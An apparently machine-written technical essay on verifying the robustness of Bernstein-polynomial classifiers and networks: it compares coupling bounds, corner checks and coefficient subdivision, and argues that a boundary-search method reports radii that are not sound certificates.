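| Infinity-norm | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.161 | C |

The coupling bound certifies 82% of the true radius in the 1-norm but only 46% in the infinity-norm. In the infinity-norm, the bound allows a lead to shrink by up to 4 per unit of distance, but at this input A's lead over B shrinks by at most 2.0 per unit and its lead over C by at most 2.5.

The corner check finds the infinity-norm radius of 0.161. At r = 0.16, A still leads at all four corners of the box, though at (0.48, 0.34) it leads C by only 0.343 to 0.340. At r = 0.17, C wins at (0.49, 0.35) with 0.350 to A's 0.332. Checking only the runner-up, B, would give a false radius of 0.18, because A still beats B at that corner. The radius 0.161 is also a better certificate for the 1-norm and the 2-norm than either bound in the table.

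### Higher degrees: bounds from the coefficients

Above degree 1, the smoothed scores can curve along a feature, so the lowest lead may be inside the box. Suppose there is one feature, the degree is 2, and the base scores at the grid points 0, 0.5 and 1 are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8 for cat and 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2 for dog. Cat's smoothed lead is 0.6 at both ends but −0.1 in the middle, so checking only the ends would miss the change of label.

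The differences between the base scores, here 0.6, −0.8 and 0.6, are the Bernstein coefficients of the lead. The lead at any point is a weighted average of these coefficients, with no negative weights, so it lies between the smallest and the largest. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, the smallest coefficient is −0.8, so this bound doesn't guarantee the label near any particular input.

On a shorter interval, the same polynomial has different coefficients, which we get by repeatedly averaging neighbouring ones. For the interval from 0 to 0.3, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. The first round gives 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.18 and −0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.38. Averaging these two with the same weights gives 0.012. The new coefficients are the first number at each stage: 0.6, 0.18 and 0.012. All are positive, so cat leads throughout the interval.

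For an input of 0.1, this certifies a radius of 0.2, because the feature can't go below 0. The true radius is 0.211, and the coupling bound gives only 0.087.

*The Bernstein Algorithm* (Garloff, 1993) describes the same procedure for polynomials in several variables on a box. If the smallest Bernstein coefficient is positive, the polynomial is positive on the whole box. The coefficients at the corners equal the polynomial's values there, so if the smallest coefficient is at a corner, it is the polynomial's exact minimum on the box. At degree 1 every coefficient is at a corner, so this method reduces to the corner check.

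The coefficients can be far from the true range. In one of Garloff's examples, a polynomial of degree 10 has a minimum of −1 and a smallest coefficient of −9. Dividing the box and computing new coefficients for each part improves the bound. Halving the sides reduces the guaranteed limit on the error by a factor of four. A program can therefore keep dividing until it has proved that the lead is positive everywhere or found a point where it isn't.

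Garloff used this test to find how far the parameters of a control system can vary before it becomes unstable. He measured the variation in a weighted infinity-norm and found the limit by bisection, which took 0.12 seconds for a problem with two parameters. The same search would give infinity-norm radii for the classifiers of Kao and colleagues at any degree, to any precision if the arithmetic is exact. The number of features still limits the search, because each box has $(n+1)^d$ coefficients per class and halving every side produces $2^d$ boxes.

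### Networks with Bernstein activations

Verification researchers have avoided this exponential growth by applying Bernstein polynomials to individual neurons. *BERN-NN* (Fatnassi, Khedr and colleagues, 2022) uses them to bound the neurons of existing networks. *DeepBern-Nets* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) replaces the ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial with learned coefficients. Each polynomial has one variable, so a neuron of degree n needs n + 1 coefficients, regardless of the image's size.

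To certify an image, the program starts with the box of allowed perturbations and computes a range for every neuron, layer by layer. It recalculates each neuron's coefficients for the range of inputs it can receive, and the smallest and largest coefficients bound the neuron's output. The predicted label stays the same throughout the box if the lower bound for its class exceeds the upper bound for every other class.

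On an MNIST network with 190,426 parameters, trained on adversarial examples, this method certified 65.2% of test images at an infinity-norm radius of 0.1. General interval bounds, which don't use the coefficients, certified none. An attack left 75.3% correctly labelled, so the certified share was within about ten points of the highest possible value. The gap was wider for a CIFAR-10 network with 1.2 million parameters, where the method certified 14.7% at a radius of 2/255 and the attack left 36.7% correctly labelled.

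Khedr and Shoukry also trained networks to have good certified bounds and compared them with published results for ReLU networks of the same design. Their fully connected networks matched or beat the ReLU results in all 12 comparisons, but their convolutional networks, the more accurate kind for images, had lower certified accuracy than the ReLU networks in 8 of 12.

They also bound the slope of a Bernstein activation by 2n times its largest absolute coefficient. This bound fails if the activation's input range is shorter than 1. For example, a degree-1 activation that rises from 0 to 1 over a range of 0.1 has a slope of 10, but the bound is 2. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, state the derivative correctly, dividing by the length of the range.

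Unlike a certificate, BernBRS works backward from the output. Given a condition such as cat leading by at least some amount, it looks for the inputs in a box that satisfy it. It produces an inner set, in which every input provably satisfies the condition, and an outer set, which contains every input that does. If the condition is that the predicted class leads all others, an inner set that fills the box proves that the label is the same throughout the box.

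The program encloses each activation between two parallel lines, which it positions using the Bernstein coefficients. Combining the lines across layers gives linear bounds on the output. If these bounds are inconclusive, the program splits the range of the neuron or input coordinate that contributes most to the uncertainty.

Albool and Shoukry tested this on boxes around images, with a condition that about half of each box satisfied. The inner set covered 48% of the inputs that satisfied the condition on one CIFAR-10 network with 2.3 million parameters, and 2% on another of the same size. A baseline that uses linear bounds and splits only the input box produced an empty inner set in all 108 runs. These percentages measure how much of a set the program could identify, so they aren't comparable with certified accuracy.

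Other systems need a Bernstein substitute before the method applies. Albool and Shoukry trained one to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, a small language model they used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The substitute gave the same label as TinyBERT on 99.2% of development sentences. For one word in a sentence, they proved that 6,320 of 6,321 candidate replacements leave the substitute's label unchanged. TinyBERT itself kept its label for all 6,321, but the proof covers only the substitute.

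*RampoNN* (2025) uses Bernstein activations to search for vulnerabilities in computer-controlled physical systems. There too, the method computes bounds on a network's possible outputs for a given set of inputs.

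## Solving for the decision boundary: what the reported radius shows

The coupling bound and the corner check prove a radius for a Bernstein-smoothed classifier. Kao and colleagues instead search for a point on the decision boundary and report its distance from the input as the certified radius. Finding such a point shows that the label isn't stable beyond that distance, but a certificate has to show that it is stable up to that distance.

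### The search

The program first runs the feature extractor on the image to get a vector $x_0$ of d features. It computes the smoothed scores $\beta_i$ at $x_0$ and ranks the classes by them. It also uses the softmax of the scores, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$S_i = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}}.$$

Let the subscripts (1), (2), (3) and so on stand for the classes in order of rank at $x_0$. The program looks for a feature vector with

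$$\beta_{(1)} - \beta_{(2)} = 0, \qquad S_{(1)} = S_{(2)} = \tfrac12, \qquad S_{(3)} = \dots = S_{(d)} = 0.$$

With five features there are six equations. Together they describe a point where the top two classes tie and share all of the probability.

A solver starts at $x_0$ and searches for a minimum of $F(x) = \tfrac12\|\Phi(x)\|_2^2$, where $\Phi(x)$ lists how far each equation is from holding at $x$. The program then clips the solution to the feature cube $[0,1]^d$ and reports its p-norm distance from $x_0$.

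For the 2-norm, Kao and colleagues use the Levenberg–Marquardt method. Let J be the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every entry of Φ along every feature. Each step h solves

$$(J^\top J + \mu I)\,h = -J^\top \Phi.$$

A large damping parameter μ gives a short step in the direction in which F falls fastest, while a small μ gives a step to the point that would minimise F if Φ were linear.

For the infinity-norm, they use the dogbox method, which keeps each step inside a box around the current point. For other norms, they suggest regions of other shapes. These regions limit only the individual steps, so using a box doesn't make the final point the nearest one in the infinity-norm.

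### Equations that no input satisfies

The first equation is redundant. If the top two classes both have probability one half, their scores are equal.

The equations that set the lower-ranked classes' probabilities to zero are also redundant, because the top two probabilities, each set to 1/2, already add up to 1. Softmax probabilities are never zero, so with three or more classes no feature vector satisfies the system, and the solver can only look for an approximate solution.

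We can see how little the equations determine by computing their slopes at an imaginary point that satisfies them all. There,

$$\nabla S_{(1)} = \tfrac14\nabla(\beta_{(1)}-\beta_{(2)}), \qquad \nabla S_{(2)} = -\tfrac14\nabla(\beta_{(1)}-\beta_{(2)}),$$

and the other probabilities have zero slope. Every row of the Jacobian is a multiple of the first, so six equations do the work of one. With five unknowns, one equation leaves a four-dimensional surface of solutions, and nothing in the system picks out the point on it that is nearest to $x_0$.

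Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the Jacobian is singular and that the solution may therefore be inaccurate. They rely on the damping term μI, which keeps each Levenberg–Marquardt step well defined. The dogbox method is a worse fit for a singular Jacobian. The documentation for *least_squares*, a solver in the Python library SciPy, advises against using dogbox in this case and notes that convergence is likely to be slow.

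The compromise can also move the solution away from the nearest tie. In the earlier two-feature example, the smoothed scores are $A = (1-x_1)(1-x_2)$, $B = x_1(1-x_2)$ and $C = x_2$. At the input (0.32, 0.18), the label is A and the runner-up is B. The nearest tie is at (0.5, 0.18), 0.18 away from the input.

At that tie, A and B each have a softmax probability of 0.358, which is less than one half because C has the rest. Lowering $x_2$ while keeping $x_1$ at 0.5 preserves the tie and lowers C's probability, which reduces F. F keeps falling after $x_2$ becomes negative, so a solver without bounds leaves the square, and clipping brings its solution back to (0.5, 0). This is also the point in the square with the smallest F.

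The reported 2-norm radius is then about 0.255, although the true radius is 0.18. In the infinity-norm, the reported radius is 0.18 and the true radius is 0.161. Multiplying all the scores by 20 cuts C's probability at the nearest tie to 0.5%, but (0.5, 0) still has a smaller F.

### An upper bound, if the point is on the boundary

The search does find the nearest tie in the 2-norm in one simple case, when there are only two classes and their score gap is linear. Every Levenberg–Marquardt step is then perpendicular to the flat boundary.

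When the boundary is curved, each step depends on the slopes at the current point, and F contains no term for the distance from $x_0$. DeepFool has the same weakness. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) point out that DeepFool has "no incentive" to stay near the original input, so it typically goes further than necessary.

Croce and Hein's own attack pulls each step back towards the original input. It projects both the current point and the original input onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever the label changes, it moves a tenth of the way back to the original input and continues searching. Croce and Hein still treat the result as an approximation, because finding the exact minimum is NP-hard for non-trivial classifiers.

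A local search can also go in the wrong direction. Suppose the lead falls slowly to the right of an input and reaches zero at a distance of 0.5. To the left, it rises slightly, then drops to zero at a distance of 0.2. A solver that takes small downhill steps goes right and returns 0.5.

The program also looks only for a tie with the runner-up, which need not be the nearest class.

Each of these errors can make the reported radius too large. Goodfellow raised the same objection to measuring robustness with attacks.

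The reported distance may not even be an upper bound, because clipping can move the solution off the boundary. In the earlier example where cat leads fox by $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, the solver starts at (0.8, 0.1) and finds the tie at (0.6, −0.1). Clipping moves it to (0.6, 0), where cat still leads by 0.1. The label happens to be stable within the reported radius of 0.22, since the nearest valid tie is 0.32 away. But a point that keeps the original label gives no upper bound on the true radius. To get one, the program would have to recompute the label at the clipped point and confirm a tie or a change.

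Kao and colleagues describe their error tolerance of $1.49\times10^{-8}$ as acceptable. This is the default stopping threshold in SciPy's *root(method='lm')*, where it applies to the relative error in both the sum of squares and the solution. A small error shows that the solver has converged, but not necessarily to the nearest boundary point.

### An objective that could give a lower bound

For a two-dimensional illustration, Kao and colleagues minimise a different function, which does include the distance:

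$$\hat F(x) = \tfrac12\bigl(\beta_{(1)}(x)-\beta_{(2)}(x)\bigr)^2 + \|x_0-x\|_2^2.$$

The paper doesn't mention that the global minimum of $\hat F$ gives a valid lower bound on the 2-norm distance from $x_0$ to the nearest tie between the top two classes. If this distance is r, then $\hat F = r^2$ at that tie, because the first term of $\hat F$ is zero there. The global minimum is therefore at most $r^2$, and its square root is at most r. The minimizer is also at most r from $x_0$.

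At the toy picture (0.8, 0.3), cat leads fox by 0.3, and darkening the first pixel by t reduces the lead to 0.3 − t. The minimum is at t = 0.1, where $\hat F = 0.03$. This gives a lower bound of √0.03 ≈ 0.17 on the distance to fox, which is actually 0.3.

To produce a certificate, the program would also have to repeat the calculation for every rival class and prove that it had found the global minimum. SciPy's solver searches only for a local minimum. In the earlier example with ties at 0.5 and 0.2, the lead could be steep enough that the local minimum on the right is more than 0.2 away.

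### The conservative constant

Kao and colleagues know that their radii can be too large, and they offer an adjustment. Instead of looking for a tie, the solver looks for a point where the top class still leads by

$$\xi = \frac{\beta_{(1)}(x_0)-\beta_{(2)}(x_0)}{C},$$

where C is a constant chosen by the user. The target probabilities change to $1/(1+e^{-\xi})$ for the top class and $1/(1+e^{\xi})$ for the runner-up. These still add up to 1, so the adjusted system has no exact solution with three or more classes either.

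With C = 5, the solver searches for a point where the lead has fallen to a fifth of its original value. If the boundary is flat and the solver finds the nearest such point, the reported radius is 80% of the distance to the boundary. As C grows, the target approaches a tie and the reported radius increases.

The adjustment would make the radius safe if someone had proved that the search never overestimates by more than a known factor. Nobody has, and no such factor exists for all classifiers. In the earlier four-pixel example, the runner-up's boundary is 0.9 away in the 1-norm and a third class's boundary is 0.4 away. With C = 5, the reported radius would still be 0.72 even if the search found the runner-up's boundary exactly. Reducing it to 0.4 requires a C of at most 1.8, and changing the third class's weights can make the required C arbitrarily close to 1.

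Kao and colleagues give no rule for choosing C. They compare the results for several values of C with those of an attack and note that in some scenarios only a small C is conservative enough. A value chosen this way depends on how strong the attack was.

### From features back to the image

The solver measures distances between features, but an attacker changes pixels. To connect the two, Kao and colleagues rescale every layer of the feature extractor to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the 2-norm, a step called spectral normalisation. If the layers simply follow one another, the extractor G as a whole also has a constant of at most 1:

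$$\|G(I)-G(I')\|_2 \le \|I-I'\|_2.$$

A proved 2-norm radius in feature space therefore carries over to the image unchanged.

Other norms need extra factors. Let D be the number of colour values in the image and d the number of features. If p is at least 2, the norm inequalities give

$$\|G(I)-G(I')\|_p \le \|G(I)-G(I')\|_2 \le \|I-I'\|_2 \le D^{1/2-1/p}\,\|I-I'\|_p.$$

A feature radius of $r_p$ therefore guarantees an image radius of only $r_p/D^{1/2-1/p}$. For the infinity-norm on CIFAR-10, that means dividing by 55.4.

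If p is between 1 and 2, the loss comes from the features:

$$\|G(I)-G(I')\|_p \le d^{1/p-1/2}\,\|G(I)-G(I')\|_2 \le d^{1/p-1/2}\,\|I-I'\|_p.$$

For the 1-norm with five features, we divide by √5, or about 2.24.

We can't improve these factors if we know only the 2-norm Lipschitz constant. An extractor that sums all the colour values and divides by √D attains the first factor, for the infinity-norm. An extractor that divides a single colour value by √5 and copies the result into all five features attains the second, for the 1-norm.

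A proved 2-norm radius $r_2$ in feature space guarantees an image radius of $r_2$ for p up to 2 and $r_2/D^{1/2-1/p}$ for larger p. Both are at least as large as the image radii obtained from $r_p$, so solving for a separate infinity-norm radius in feature space doesn't help to protect the image.

All of this requires a proved feature radius. The radius the program reports is at best an upper bound on the true feature radius, which is itself a lower bound on the true image radius, so we can't tell from these bounds whether the reported radius is above or below the true image radius. The boundary point that the solver finds may not correspond to any image, so it doesn't prove that an adversarial example exists.

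### Skip connections

The Lipschitz constant of 1 also fails for the network in the main experiments, a residual network with 110 layers. Such a network consists of blocks with skip connections, which add a block's input x to the output g(x) of its layers. Even if g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2:

$$\|g(x)+x-g(x')-x'\|_2 \le \|g(x)-g(x')\|_2+\|x-x'\|_2 \le 2\|x-x'\|_2.$$

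The standard 110-layer design has 54 blocks of two layers each, plus a first and a last layer. Multiplying a factor of 2 for each block gives a worst-case constant of $2^{54}$, or about $1.8\times10^{16}$. A proved feature radius of 0.5 would guarantee an image radius of about $3\times10^{-17}$.

A network would reach this bound if the layers in each block copied their input. A trained network's constant may be far smaller, but a certificate requires proof of that. Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the constant can double with every skip connection, list this as a source of error, and leave it to future work. Halving the sum in each block would restore a constant of 1, but the network would have to be trained with that change.

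### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Kao and colleagues certified 500 CIFAR-10 test images, using smoothing of degree 1 and five features. Each image took 6.48 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 15 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. But only the Gaussian procedure proves a radius. Their solver searches for a boundary point, with no bound on the chance that its radius is too large. It is deterministic only in the sense that it returns the same radius every time, even if that radius is wrong.

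Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 93.7% to 87.4%, mainly because of adversarial training, which used a 20-step attack with a 2-norm budget of 0.1.

The main result is a certified curve, which plots certified accuracy against radius, counting the reported radii as certificates. Kao and colleagues compared it with published results for two versions of Gaussian smoothing, one of which also used adversarial training. For each version, they used the two noise levels with the highest ordinary accuracy, σ = 0.12 and σ = 0.25. Their own curve started higher, stayed higher up to a radius of about 0.5, and was still above zero beyond 1.0.

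The curve depended heavily on the network. At radius zero it ranged from 81% for VGG19 to 89% for a wide residual network, and at some radii networks differed by more than ten percentage points. Adversarial training raised the curve. On MNIST, a higher smoothing degree gave smaller reported radii.

To check the radii, Kao and colleagues attacked the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with a 20-step attack at 2-norm budgets from 0 to 1.5. The certified curve stayed below the share of images that survived the attack.

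This is encouraging, because a certified curve above the attack curve at any radius would have meant that at least one reported radius was false.

However, the curves compare shares of images, not individual images. Suppose that at some radius 250 of the 500 images (50%) have a certificate and 275 (55%) survive the attack. As few as 25 images might be in both groups, so the attack could have broken 225 images that supposedly had a certificate, without the curves crossing. A stricter test would attack each image within its own reported radius.

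Even that test could miss errors, because attacks can fail. The feature extractor may also shrink most image changes, so a radius that is too large in feature space could still be safe for the image. The low curve would then be due to this shrinking rather than to the solver's accuracy.

Kao and colleagues report that the method is less accurate for inputs far from the boundary, which they attribute to the solver's starting point. They consider these inputs less important because a person could see the changes needed to reach the boundary. But these inputs have the largest radii, so the inaccuracy mostly affects the part of the curve beyond 1.0. They also warn that applying the search directly to a deep network may give inaccurate results, and they left out ImageNet because of the computing time.

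### Counterexamples that attacks miss

The failure of attacks to find counterexamples has misled researchers even about programs designed to produce proofs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The verifier Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a set of tests on image transformers, and no participant had a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

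Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known counterexamples that attacks rarely find. For half of the inputs, they chose a random perturbation within the budget and trained the network to give the perturbed input a wrong label by a small margin. At the same time, they trained it to resist attacks everywhere else. They then discarded every counterexample that a stronger attack could find.

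The final benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in the established verifiers Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN. Attacks fail to find these counterexamples, so their results do not contradict a false certificate.

The rules of VNN-COMP also separate the two kinds of evidence. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a verifier can report that a property holds, that it is violated, or that the answer is unknown. If verifiers disagree, a claim of violation counts as correct only if it comes with a valid counterexample, which the organisers check by running the network on it. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a verifier's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 93.75% of the time.

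By this standard, a boundary point from the solver of Kao and colleagues could support a claim that the label changes nearby in feature space, once someone had checked the label at that point, but it could never support a claim that the label is stable.

### Minimum-norm attacks and exact distances in 2026

Researchers now use searches of this kind as minimum-norm attacks and treat the distances they find as upper bounds on the true distance to the boundary. Scionis and colleagues run a pool of attacks and call the curve based on the shortest distances found the "attack frontier". They then measure how close a selection of attacks that needs less computation comes to it. With 4,000 passes through the network per image, their selection for the 2-norm matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defended networks. Their selection for the 1-norm did so on 8 networks with 4,000 passes and on all 13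 with 12,000. More computation lowers the upper bound, but even the shortest distances found by the whole pool can be longer than the true distances.

A search can also prove the exact distance if it finds every candidate for the nearest point. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks*, do this for classifiers whose scores are polynomials, which includes Bernstein-smoothed ones. For the predicted class c and each rival j, they solve

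$$x - x_0 + \lambda\,\nabla(f_j-f_c)(x) = 0, \qquad f_j(x) = f_c(x),$$

where λ is an extra unknown. The second equation requires a tie. The first requires the line from $x_0$ to x to meet the boundary at a right angle, as the shortest line must wherever the gap has a nonzero slope. Kao and colleagues have no equation of this kind. Any boundary points where the slope is zero need a separate check.

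The paper uses homotopy continuation, which starts from a simpler system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the real one, and follows every solution, including complex ones. The smallest distance from $x_0$ to a real solution, over all rivals, is the true 2-norm radius. If a third class outscores both c and j at one of these ties, the minimum is unaffected, because c lost its lead earlier on the line from $x_0$ and so another tie is closer.

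In the two-feature example, the equations for B have two solutions, at distances of 0.18 and 0.82. The nearest tie with C is about 0.21 away. The true radius is the smallest of these distances, 0.18, but the search of Kao and colleagues gives 0.255.

The drawback is the number of solutions. For a polynomial of total degree m in d variables, the formula of Alexandr and colleagues allows up to

$$m\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}(m-1)^i.$$

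With five features, smoothing of degree 1 gives polynomials of total degree up to 5, which have at most 1,705 solutions per rival. Smoothing of degree 7 raises the total degree to as much as 35 and the limit to about 48 million. Polynomials with special structure can have far fewer solutions. A simplified attention layer with four inputs had 17, compared with 45 for a typical polynomial of the same degree. But the largest attention layers that Alexandr and colleagues analysed had ten inputs, and they describe scaling to much larger networks as a central challenge.
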